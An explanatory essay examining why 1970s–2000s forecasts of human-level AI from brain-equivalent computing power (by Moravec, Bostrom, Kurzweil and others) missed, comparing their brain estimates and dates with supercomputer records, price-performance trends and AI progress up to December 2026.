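# Why early forecasts of human-level AI from brain-equivalent computing power missed, and what the misses teach

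## What is a brain-equivalent compute forecast?

A brain-equivalent compute forecast is a prediction, based on computing speed, of when AI will be able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do (human-level AI). The forecaster estimates how many elementary calculations the human brain performs each second, extrapolates past trends to find when computers will run that fast, and expects human-level AI at about that time. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well-known forecasts like this between the late 1980s and 2005, with brain estimates from roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Moravec's estimate was 10^14. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed that by October 2005, when Bostrom recorded its speed as 2.6 × 10^14 in a postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), but human-level AI did not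 follow.

The three main possible explanations for the misses are that forecasters misjudged the brain, neglected software, or measured the wrong kind of computing. Each is an objection to a different part of the same argument, which uses only a few units and some arithmetic with doublings.

### Speeds and totals

An operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding or comparing two numbers. Operations per second (ops) measure a machine's speed. The figures are large, so forecasters write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or a hundred trillion. Each step in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so 10^17 is 1,000 times as large as 10^14.

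Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. One MIPS is 10^6 ops, so his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain is 10^14 ops. AI researchers today usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point, and write FLOP/s for the number per second.

None of these units is exact. The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, has a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. Specialized hardware is even harder to rate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else. A FLOP count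 also leaves out the work of moving data within the machine, which can use more resources than the arithmetic. Still, estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000, so the choice between counting instructions and FLOP matters little.

FLOP/s measures the speed of computation, like liters per minute, while FLOP measures the total amount, like liters. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, a habit that the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* argues against. Confusing the two can lead to large errors. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, which a supercomputer running at 10^18 FLOP/s could do in 10^5 seconds, a little over a day. Anyone who misread 10^23 as a speed would conclude that the job needed a machine 100,000 times faster.

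The two kinds of number correspond to two stages in the life of an AI system. Developers first train the system by adjusting it repeatedly on large amounts of data, and the total number of operations they use is its training compute. People then use the finished system, and the speed needed to run it is its running compute. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the training of a recent leading model at about 10^26 FLOP and the writing of one chatbot reply at about 10^14. A language model needs roughly two FLOP for each of its active parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a reply of 500 tokens, Epoch AI gets 2 × 10^11 × 500 = 10^14 FLOP.

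If each operation counts as one FLOP, a computer matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10^14 operations per second, would finish the reply in one second at full speed. Training the model would take the same computer 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years.

The early brain estimates all describe how much computing a grown brain does per second and leave out whatever it took to form that brain. Moravec was aware of the distinction. He expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to do the training, after which manufacturers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. But he still extrapolated to the speed of the brain.

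### Moore's law and the arithmetic of doubling

In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points for the number of components on a chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an entry on the origins of Moore's law, the line implied a doubling every 12 months and 65,000 components per chip by 1975. In 1975 Moore revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law also gives two years and adds that the cost rises only minimally.

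Moore's law in this form describes how many transistors fit on a chip, but an AI forecaster wants to know how much computing power money can buy. Bostrom proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, or price-performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks this in FLOP/s per dollar for the graphics chips (GPUs) on which developers train most AI systems. Price-performance is the better guide because a buyer can link many chips together. In a 2000 postscript, Bostrom wrote that the relevant question is how much computing power a sum like 100 million dollars will buy, whatever the speed of a single processor.

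If the doubling time is steady, we can convert any gap between the computing we have and the computing we want into years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2^10 = 1,024, so a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. Ten doublings take 10 years if each takes 12 months, and 15 years if each takes 18. In general, a gap of factor F takes D × log2(F) years to close, where D is the doubling time in years and log2(F) is the number of doublings.

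| Gap to close | Doublings | Years at 12 months each | Years at 18 months each | Years at 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 10 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

In the 1990s, it was unclear which doubling time a forecast should use. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) estimated that computer power doubled every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the time he was writing. For comparison, Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years and grows by a factor of 1,000 in about 17 years.

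The table also shows why these forecasters could accept a very rough estimate of the brain's computing power. At the faster rates, an estimate that is ten times too low moves the date by only three to five years, as Bostrom pointed out when defending a synapse count he admitted was debatable. An error in the doubling time matters more the further computing power has to grow. If it has to grow a millionfold, a doubling time of 18 months instead of 12 delays the date by ten years.

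### The argument in four steps

Written out, the forecast runs as follows.

1. The human brain performs R operations per second.
2. Computers will reach R in year T.
3. Software that can turn such speed into intelligence will be ready by about T.
4. So human-level AI will arrive near T.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described nearly all of a brain-equivalent compute forecast in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He wrote that optimism about human-level AI rests on the belief that a single computer will match the brain's raw power in 20 to 30 years and that "software will not lag far behind".

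Forecasters estimated R in more than one way. Moravec compared the work of the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with that of robot vision programs, then scaled up to the whole brain. Bostrom also multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the rate of signals, which gave an upper figure of 10^17.

For the second step, Katja Grace (2015), who researches AI forecasting, listed four inputs: the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware the brain's work needs, and how much anyone is likely to pay. If a dollar buys p operations per second today and the buyer has B dollars, then T lies D × log2(R / (p × B)) years ahead. The budget B is easy to overlook, but it strongly affects the date. Moravec thought the largest supercomputers would have more than enough power within about a decade, but he saw no reason why anyone would tie up a $20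 million machine to imitate one person, so he based his date on machines costing about $1,000. That budget is smaller by a factor of 20,000, or about 14 doublings, which adds 14 years at the fast rate and 21 at the slower one. The same R and the same trend can therefore give one date before 2010 and another in the 2020s.

The first two steps estimate when the hardware will arrive. Only the third turns that date into a forecast about AI, and forecasters handled it differently. Moravec held that AI programs tend to improve as quickly as researchers get faster machines, so software needed no separate date. Bostrom treated software separately, guessing that neuroscience would need about fifteen years, until roughly 2012, to learn enough about the brain's basic principles for engineers to copy them. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber was more guarded. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007),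 he called continued hardware growth a trivial prediction but asked whether theory and practical software would keep up.

### When supply meets requirement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks figures from biology are almost useless for estimating how much computing AI needs. In his view, the arrival date depends on three factors: the computing power available over time, which people can measure and which has grown fairly steadily; the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, which is much harder to graph; and the amount of computing that AI requires at any given level of knowledge. People who understand little about intelligence might need a far larger machine to produce it than people who understand a lot.

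It helps to write this as a condition. Let C(t) be the computing available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge in that year, and Q(K) the computing needed by builders who know K. Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year when

C(t) ≥ Q(K(t)).

The left side rises as hardware improves and budgets grow. The right side falls, because knowledge accumulates. AI arrives where the two curves cross.

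A falling requirement can shorten the wait considerably. Suppose the supply of computing power is 1,000 times too small and doubles every 18 months. If the requirement stays fixed, the gap closes in 15 years. If the requirement also halves every 16 months, the gap closes in about seven years, because gains from hardware and from better methods multiply. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made this point and found that halving rate between 2012 and 2019 for the training compute needed to match one early image-recognition system. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price users pay for a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. That figure combines changes in supply and in the requirement, since cheaper hardware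 and market forces contribute to it along with better algorithms.

Some forecasters hold the compute requirement fixed instead of lowering it as methods improve. They multiply the available training compute by the gain from better methods and call the product effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in these terms. Both approaches give the same date for when available compute reaches the requirement.

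The example with the factor of 1,000 depends on knowing the size of the gap, which nobody knew for human-level AI. Researchers can measure how fast the requirement falls for a task that machines already do, but they have no starting point for the curve when no machine has done the task. The four-step argument relies instead on an assumption based on the brain, that the requirement will have fallen to about R by year T.

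Each explanation for the misses disputes a different part of that assumption. One is that the forecasters misestimated the brain's computing power and so set R at the wrong value. If the true figure is 10^17 rather than Moravec's 10^14, the crossing comes ten to 15 years later at the doubling times of the 1990s, but the rest of the argument could still hold.

If they neglected software, the error is in the third step. R might be a good measure of the brain while Q(K(T)), the computing that people with the knowledge of year T would have needed, was far larger. Perhaps no machine of practical size would have been enough. The length of the delay then depends on the pace of research and can't be calculated from Moore's law.

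The remaining explanation is that the forecasters may have drawn both curves on the wrong scale. They compared what the brain does in a second with what a computer does in a second. If the harder requirement is the total computation spent on training, then C(t) should count all the operations a developer can afford over a run lasting weeks or months, and a machine can reach R and still be far from the crossing. In 2005, Blue Gene/L was faster than Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but at that speed it would have needed about 12,000 years to train a leading model of 2026.

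## Who made these forecasts, and what dates did they give?

A forecaster who extrapolates computing power to the brain's level can give three dates. The supercomputer date is when the world's fastest machine matches the brain's speed. The affordable date is when an ordinary laboratory or household can buy a machine that fast. The AI date is when human-level AI exists. In the late 1990s Moravec put these at about 2008, the 2020s and 2040. Later writers have sometimes confused these dates, and the best-known example is the claim that Moravec predicted AI by 2010.

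### Moravec in the 1970s

Moravec began estimating the brain's speed as a student at Stanford, where programs for simple stereoscopic vision ran far too slowly on a PDP-10, which executed about a million instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arriving at about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the PDP-10's speed. He wrote this up in 1974. Other AI researchers found the figure "horribly pessimistic", since the orthodox view was that existing computers were fast enough. Moravec still thought the gap could close quickly. Transistor costs were falling a hundredfold every decade, and he estimated that an effort the size of the Apollo program could connect a million single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

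Two years later, Moravec (1976) proposed a much cheaper plan. He argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that the millionfold gap could close within a decade, and he worked out the price in a companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). A small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so $1 million bought a thousand of them, but matching a brain would take a million computers. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and by another factor of ten in the next five. By the late 1980s, $1 million would buy brain-equivalent hardware, and he thought human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". His 2004 account mentions only the version that cost billions, which makes the early forecasts look more cautious than they were.

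In the same essays, Moravec also rates the brain at 4 × 10^13 bits per second. This figure uses a different unit, which measures how many distinct states a machine could move into, so it isn't a higher estimate. The PDP-10 rated nearly 10^7 on that scale, so the ratio between brain and computer was still in the low millions.

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) gave later dates for the hardware. He expected brain-equivalent computing power to exist within a decade at great cost, and in a $10 million general-purpose computer by the start of the 21st century. He thought specialized circuits might cut the price to a year's salary within 20 years. He added that such a computer would also need the right programs, and that the time needed to write them was "a matter of controversy".

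In the 1978 essay, Moravec also gave a date for AI that didn't depend on any estimate of computing power. He wrote that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, a similar time to get from worms to simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to get from those to humans. Technology, in his account, produced electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. Since these steps were 30 years apart, he concluded, "By analogy we ought to have truly smart machines by 2010."

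### From *Mind Children* to *Robot*

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid his estimate for his book *Mind Children* (1988). This time he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13 ops. He extrapolated the falling cost of computing and projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He expected "human equivalence" in machines within forty years, or by 2028. In the book's opening, which Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted, he predicted that robots with human intelligence would be "common within fifty years", or by 2038.

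In 2004 Moravec remembered the prediction slightly differently, as 10^13 ops in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The two versions are consistent. Going from a $10 million machine in 2010 to a $1,000 machine in 2030 means a 10,000-fold fall in price, which takes about 13 doublings of price-performance, one every 18 months. At this rate a $10,000 machine would arrive around 2025.

Moravec kept to a similar schedule in the next few years. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected computer power to increase a thousandfold within a decade, which would allow robots with the senses and motor skills of a reptile. He expected robots that reason like humans to take about half a century.

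For his next book Moravec scaled from retina to brain by volume instead of neuron count, because neurons in the brain are usually much larger than those in the retina. This raised his estimate tenfold, to 10^14 ops, which by itself would have delayed an affordable machine by several years. But new data convinced him that the cost of computing was falling faster than he had thought, so he again expected a $1,000 machine by about 2030. In his 1998 article on when hardware would match the brain, he put such machines in the 2020s and expected computers to surpass even people's strongest skills "within another half century".

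A more specific AI date appeared at about the same time. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article, forecast a machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. The publisher's description of *Robot* (1999) has the same date, with machines surpassing people by 2050. In the article he laid out the steps on the way:

| Robot's abilities | Computing power in MIPS |
|---|---|
| Lizard, by 2010 | 5,000 |
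| Mouse | 100,000 |
| Monkey | 5 million |
| Human, by 2040 | 100 million |

Moravec judged that personal computers in 1999 were about a million times too weak for the last step. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings, or 20 years at the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s, but he allowed 30 or 40 years. He said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after their computers had enough power to match the whole brain. He saw no evidence of such a skill yet.

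In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, whether Moravec's view implied that funders should dismiss most AI researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec replied with a toy model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, full AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The researchers succeed in year 20, when their own machines reach the required speed. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, the hardware is ready in year 14.

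Moravec doubted that ten people could make the necessary discoveries in that time. Even if they did, most users might have to wait several more years for a machine they could afford. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second of computing power, but he considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances at the time. His argument concerned the computers AI researchers had, which were usually far slower than the fastest in the world.

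### Did Moravec predict AI for 2010?

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue attacking forecasts of this kind. It opens with an imaginary Moravec who presents *Mind Children* and projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". The blogger Scott Alexander repeated the date in *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the ensuing debate, and asked why there was no human-level AI in 2010 even though Moravec had been nearly right about processing power.

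In *Mind Children*, however, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 ops by 2010 at the latest if the trend continued. His date for human equivalence was 2028. He may have meant finished intelligence or only the computing power for it, but neither reading makes the date 2010.

Yudkowsky's version still has some basis. Moravec expected AI to keep pace with hardware, so brain-equivalent machines in 2010 might seem to imply AI in 2010. He could also be read more generously as giving a window from 2010, when the first machine would be fast enough, to 2030, when cheap ones would be. But his 1998 exchange with Hanson shows that he had researchers' own machines in mind, not supercomputers, and his forecasts of AI itself fall late in that window or after it.

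So the attribution to *Mind Children* is wrong. Moravec predicted "truly smart machines" for 2010 in a 1978 forecast, ten years before the book, and based the date on evolution's timetable. That forecast missed, but the AI dates in *Mind Children*, 2028 and 2038, are still in the future at the end of 2026.

### Bostrom's ranges

Bostrom gave ranges where Moravec usually gave a single figure. In the 1998 paper, he estimated that human-level AI would probably need between 10^14 ops, which was Moravec's estimate, and 10^17 ops. Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 or 18 months, he forecast that the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

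We can check these dates against his starting point, the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. The lower figure was about six doublings away, which gives the beginning of 2004 or 2007. The higher figure was 16 doublings away, which gives the beginning of 2014 or 2022. Bostrom's published dates match these or are up to two years later.

He also said that these dates were for supercomputers. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for machines of the same power, depending on funding. Leading AI laboratories would then have 10^14 ops by 2018 at the latest and 10^17 by 2034. The later dates were less certain, because Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. After that, he wrote, forecasters would have to ask what was physically feasible, which might not be enough to predict when anyone would build it.

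Bostrom gives his date for AI itself in the abstract, where he outlines "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will arrive in the first third of the 21st century, or by 2033. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This is a higher standard than human-level AI, though he expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly.

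In March 2008 he added a postscript explaining that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and hadn't meant to deny that there was a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability below 50%. A reader in 1998 could easily have missed this, since the paper contained no probability. Still, the original wording partly supports him, because he called it "likely" that someone would assemble the necessary hardware by 2025, but only "not implausible" that researchers would know enough about the brain within 15 years to write the software.

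His other postscripts concern hardware. In 2000 Bostrom judged that progress was somewhat ahead of schedule, because IBM planned a machine of more than 10^15 ops for around 2005. In 2005 he discussed the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, which had set out to simulate a small column of brain tissue, including the branching shapes of individual neurons. He calculated that simulating a whole brain in such detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops, or 200 times his original upper figure. He wrote that if the project succeeded, it would give hard evidence of an upper bound on the computing power needed for AI, and he didn't treat the figure as a new requirement.

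### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil made the most precise predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. He repeated the estimate in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He wrote that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010 and personal computers by around 2020, "in line with my earlier predictions". Elsewhere in the essay, however, he used a mathematical model to derive a date of about 2023 for the $1,000 computer.

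The model differs from Moore's law in one important respect. Kurzweil had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the 20th century and concluded that the growth rate was itself growing. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years early in the century and was doubling every year by its end. He fitted this curve:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y. The formula gives 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000, with a doubling about every 14 months, and 1.1 × 10^16 for 2023, with a doubling every 11 months. If growth had continued at the formula's rate for 2000, $1,000 would not have bought 10^16 calculations per second until about 2027. Assuming that growth accelerates therefore brings the date forward by three or four years.

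Another assumption makes a larger difference. From 2000 onward, Kurzweil counted the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He equated that saving with about six years of progress. Without it, his model would put affordable brain-equivalent computing in the late 2020s.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil halved his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^16 but kept his date of "around 2023". On his curve, halving the estimate moves the date by less than a year. The appendix also gives a figure of 10^19 for simulating the important behavior of every neuron and connection, close to the one Bostrom calculated in the same year. Kurzweil didn't use this figure for his dates, but with it the formula would give a date of about 2032.

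Kurzweil predicted, and bet, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine must converse so well that judges can't tell it from a person. The date was six years after he expected the hardware to be affordable. He said hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected researchers to find the software by studying the brain. AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, objects in its analysis *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) that he never measured the speed of that work in years or compared it with the speed of hardware progress. His argument therefore doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

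Kurzweil's most famous date, 2045, is for the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it would transform human life. As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world would be spending $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then provide 10^26 calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, each year's new machines would provide a billion times more, and he placed the Singularity then. AI Impacts found no clear reason for choosing that multiple. Machines with the computing power of all human brains might already be disruptive enough in the early 2030s.

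### Yudkowsky and Legg

In 1999, more than two decades before he criticized Moravec, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as a realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human intelligence.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, settled on a date in the 2020s for human-level AI after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. At the end of 2011, Legg published the forecast as a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. The average was later because the distribution allowed for AI arriving decades after 2025 but not decades before it. The forecast applied only if nothing as drastic as a nuclear war happened first.

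### The dates side by side

Few of these forecasters said that human-level AI would arrive as soon as a supercomputer matched the brain. Moravec in 1988 and Kurzweil in 2005 both expected it about 20 years after that. The AI dates that have clearly passed are Moravec's from the 1970s, Yudkowsky's 2020, and the year Legg thought most likely. Most of the others fall between 2028 and 2040.

Only Kurzweil used the phrase "necessary but not sufficient" about hardware, but Bostrom also wrote that superintelligence needs software as well as hardware. Moravec had made the same point in 1978. A dash in the table means there is no figure or date to report.

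| Forecaster and year | Brain estimate (ops) | Supercomputer date | Affordable date | AI date | Is hardware enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | About 1984, with an Apollo-scale effort | – | – | – |
| Moravec, 1976 | 10^12 | – | Late 1980s, for $1 million | Perhaps the 1980s | No, it also needs programs |
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 | Late 1980s, at great cost | About 2000 | 2010, by analogy with evolution | No, it also needs programs |
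| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Before 2010, for $10 million | 2030, for $1,000 | 2028; common by 2038 | – |
| Moravec, 1998–1999 | 10^14 | About 2008 | 2020s, for $1,000 | 2040 | Software keeps pace with it |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2004–2008 for the low figure, 2015–2024 for the high | Up to ten years later, for AI laboratories | Superintelligence by 2033; below 50% likely, he added in 2008 | No, it also needs software |
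| Kurzweil, 1999–2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 2010 | 2019 to 2023, for $1,000 | 2029 | "Necessary but not sufficient" |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | About 2010 | About 2023, for $1,000 | 2029 | "Necessary but not sufficient" |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | – | – | – | 2020 | – |
| Legg, 2011 | – | – | – | 2025 most likely, 2028 on average | – |

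## When did computers reach those speeds, and what could AI do by then?

Supercomputers reached estimates of the brain's computing power on time. The world's fastest machine passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018, both within the ranges Bostrom gave in 1998. But at the prices of AI data-center chips, $1,000 bought Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 operations per second only around 2025, and it still buys far less than the 10^16 Kurzweil expected by 2023. Human-level AI did not follow any of the supercomputer milestones.

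### The supercomputer record

TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Blue Gene/L was the first machine to pass 10^14 FLOP/s, on the *June 2005* (2005) list. Roadrunner, which IBM built for the Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed 10^15 on the *June 2008* (2008) list. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 on the *November 2011* (2011) list, and Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10^17 on the *June 2018* (2018) list.

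The last column of the table shows when each milestone would have come if speeds had doubled every 12 or 18 months from 1.5 × 10^12 ops, Bostrom's starting point in December 1997.

| Milestone (FLOP/s) | First machine | Measured speed | Date | Date at 12- and 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L | 1.37 × 10^14 | June 2005 | 2004 and 2007 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner | 1.03 × 10^15 | June 2008 | 2007 and 2012 |
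| 10^16 | K computer | 1.05 × 10^16 | November 2011 | 2010 and 2017 |
| 10^17 | Summit | 1.22 × 10^17 | June 2018 | 2014 and 2022 |

All four dates fall inside the range, but growth slowed partway through. The record speed doubled about every 13 months from December 1997 to November 2011, then every 22 months until June 2018. The doubling time averaged 15 months over the whole period, in the middle of Bostrom's range. He had warned that Moore's law would lose its predictive power after about 2012, which is roughly when the slowdown began.

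The last milestone, 10^17 FLOP/s, could easily have come earlier. China's Sunway TaihuLight had held first place for two years at 93 petaflops, or 9.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, according to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018). A machine 8% faster would have passed the milestone in 2016.

Bostrom's progress checks were less reliable than his original extrapolation. In 2000 he expected IBM to pass 10^15 around 2005, but Blue Gene/L reached only 2.8 × 10^14 in TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), and no computer reached 10^15 until 2008. His October 2005 note that a computer had passed Moravec's estimate was correct but a few months late, and Blue Gene/L was still the only machine that fast.

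The record has doubled about every two years since 2018. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that China's LineShine leads the November 2026 list at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the Linpack test, 22 times Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain. On a second test, which depends much more on moving data through memory, LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is 1% of its Linpack speed and below Bostrom's upper estimate, so whether a supercomputer exceeds a brain estimate can depend on the kind of work it is doing.

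The list has also become a poorer guide to the world's largest computers. Only 27 new systems entered it in November 2026, the fewest ever. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) connects this to AI data centers, which now take much of the new hardware.

### What $1,000 buys

Dating the $1,000 computer is harder, because the answer depends on how many bits each number has. Many AI chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI allows for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought 8.8 × 10^13 operations per second at 16 bits or 1.75 × 10^14 at 8 bits.

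So $1,000 could buy Moravec's 10^14 operations per second around the start of 2025 if we count 8-bit operations, or in the spring of 2026 if we count 16-bit operations and assume that Epoch AI's trend continued. Both dates fit his forecast of the 2020s. The date would be later with 32-bit numbers, which Our World in Data uses for its chart, because chips process them more slowly.

These are theoretical top speeds, and the prices cover only the chip, not the rest of the computer. The prices also include Nvidia's high margins on data-center chips. Gaming graphics cards are cheaper for their speed and probably reached 10^14 some years sooner, though still in the 2020s.

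Kurzweil's forecast fails in all of these formats. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1/114 of the computing needed to reach 10^16 ops at 16 bits, and 1/57 at 8 bits. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy enough in about 2037 at 16 bits and 2035 at 8 bits. Given Epoch AI's margin of error on the doubling time, the 16-bit date could fall anywhere from 2035 to 2041. Inflation has roughly halved the value of the dollar since 1999, but correcting for it makes the dates less than two years earlier.

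Low-precision chips are arguably the fairest test of Kurzweil's forecast, since he counted the simple calculations that neural networks use and expected them to be cheap. Even by this test, his forecast was too high. His curve gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025, more than 500 times what $1,000 bought at 16-bit precision.

### Why the cheap computer came late

The forecasters were right about the recent past. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years (doubling every 14 months) over the previous 25 years. But in the last six to eight years of that period, growth slowed to tenfold every 10 to 16 years (doubling every three to five years). Grace (2017) examined graphics chips and a large collection of benchmark results and also found that prices were falling substantially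 more slowly than before.

A later study by Epoch AI found a milder slowdown. Across 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the chips that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the faster rate is much slower than the forecasters assumed. Over 15 years, computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 33,000 if it doubles every 12 months, about 1,000 if it doubles every 18 months, and about 70 if it doubles every 2.46 years.

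The number format affects the growth rate of price-performance as well as its level. Epoch AI's review of earlier work includes a 2019 analysis in which price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers but every 1.8 years for a specialized 16-bit operation that newer chips perform in a single step. Epoch AI distrusts the second figure, which came from nine data points. Anyone who compares a 32-bit speed from 2010 with an 8-bit speed from 2025 will count the change of format as a fall in price.

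Not everyone accepts that there was a slowdown. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's 20th-century plot and finds that the trend continued "essentially unabated" through 2023. Grace's article helps explain the disagreement. On a chart that covers ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, each point can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without hiding the overall trend. A 15-year slowdown can look small on such a chart but is enough to delay a $1,000 machine from the early 2020s to the late 2030s.

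### What AI could do at each milestone

In October 2005, when one computer had already passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, Bostrom saw "no dramatic breakthrough" in general AI. There was progress on narrower problems. That same month, five vehicles that could do nothing but drive themselves finished a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert. No entrant had finished the contest the year before.

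Bostrom checked again in March 2008, three months before Roadrunner passed 10^15. He noticed somewhat more interest in general AI research, but still no major breakthrough.

The K computer passed 10^16 operations per second in November 2011, matching Kurzweil's lower estimate. By then, IBM's Watson had beaten two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Watson could answer factual questions on many subjects, but it couldn't carry on a conversation or learn a new job.

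Summit passed 10^17, the top of Bostrom's range, in June 2018. The fastest computer had become almost a thousand times faster since 2005, covering the gap between Moravec's estimate and Bostrom's upper one. DeepMind's programs had already beaten the world's best players at the board game Go. In the same month that Summit passed 10^17, OpenAI published the first of its GPT language models, which developers could adapt to several kinds of text problem with a little extra training. But AI was still nowhere near human level, and no system could do an ordinary office job.

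### Where AI stands in December 2026

Eight years later, AI is good enough that people argue about whether it has reached human level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common term for roughly human-level AI, "has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

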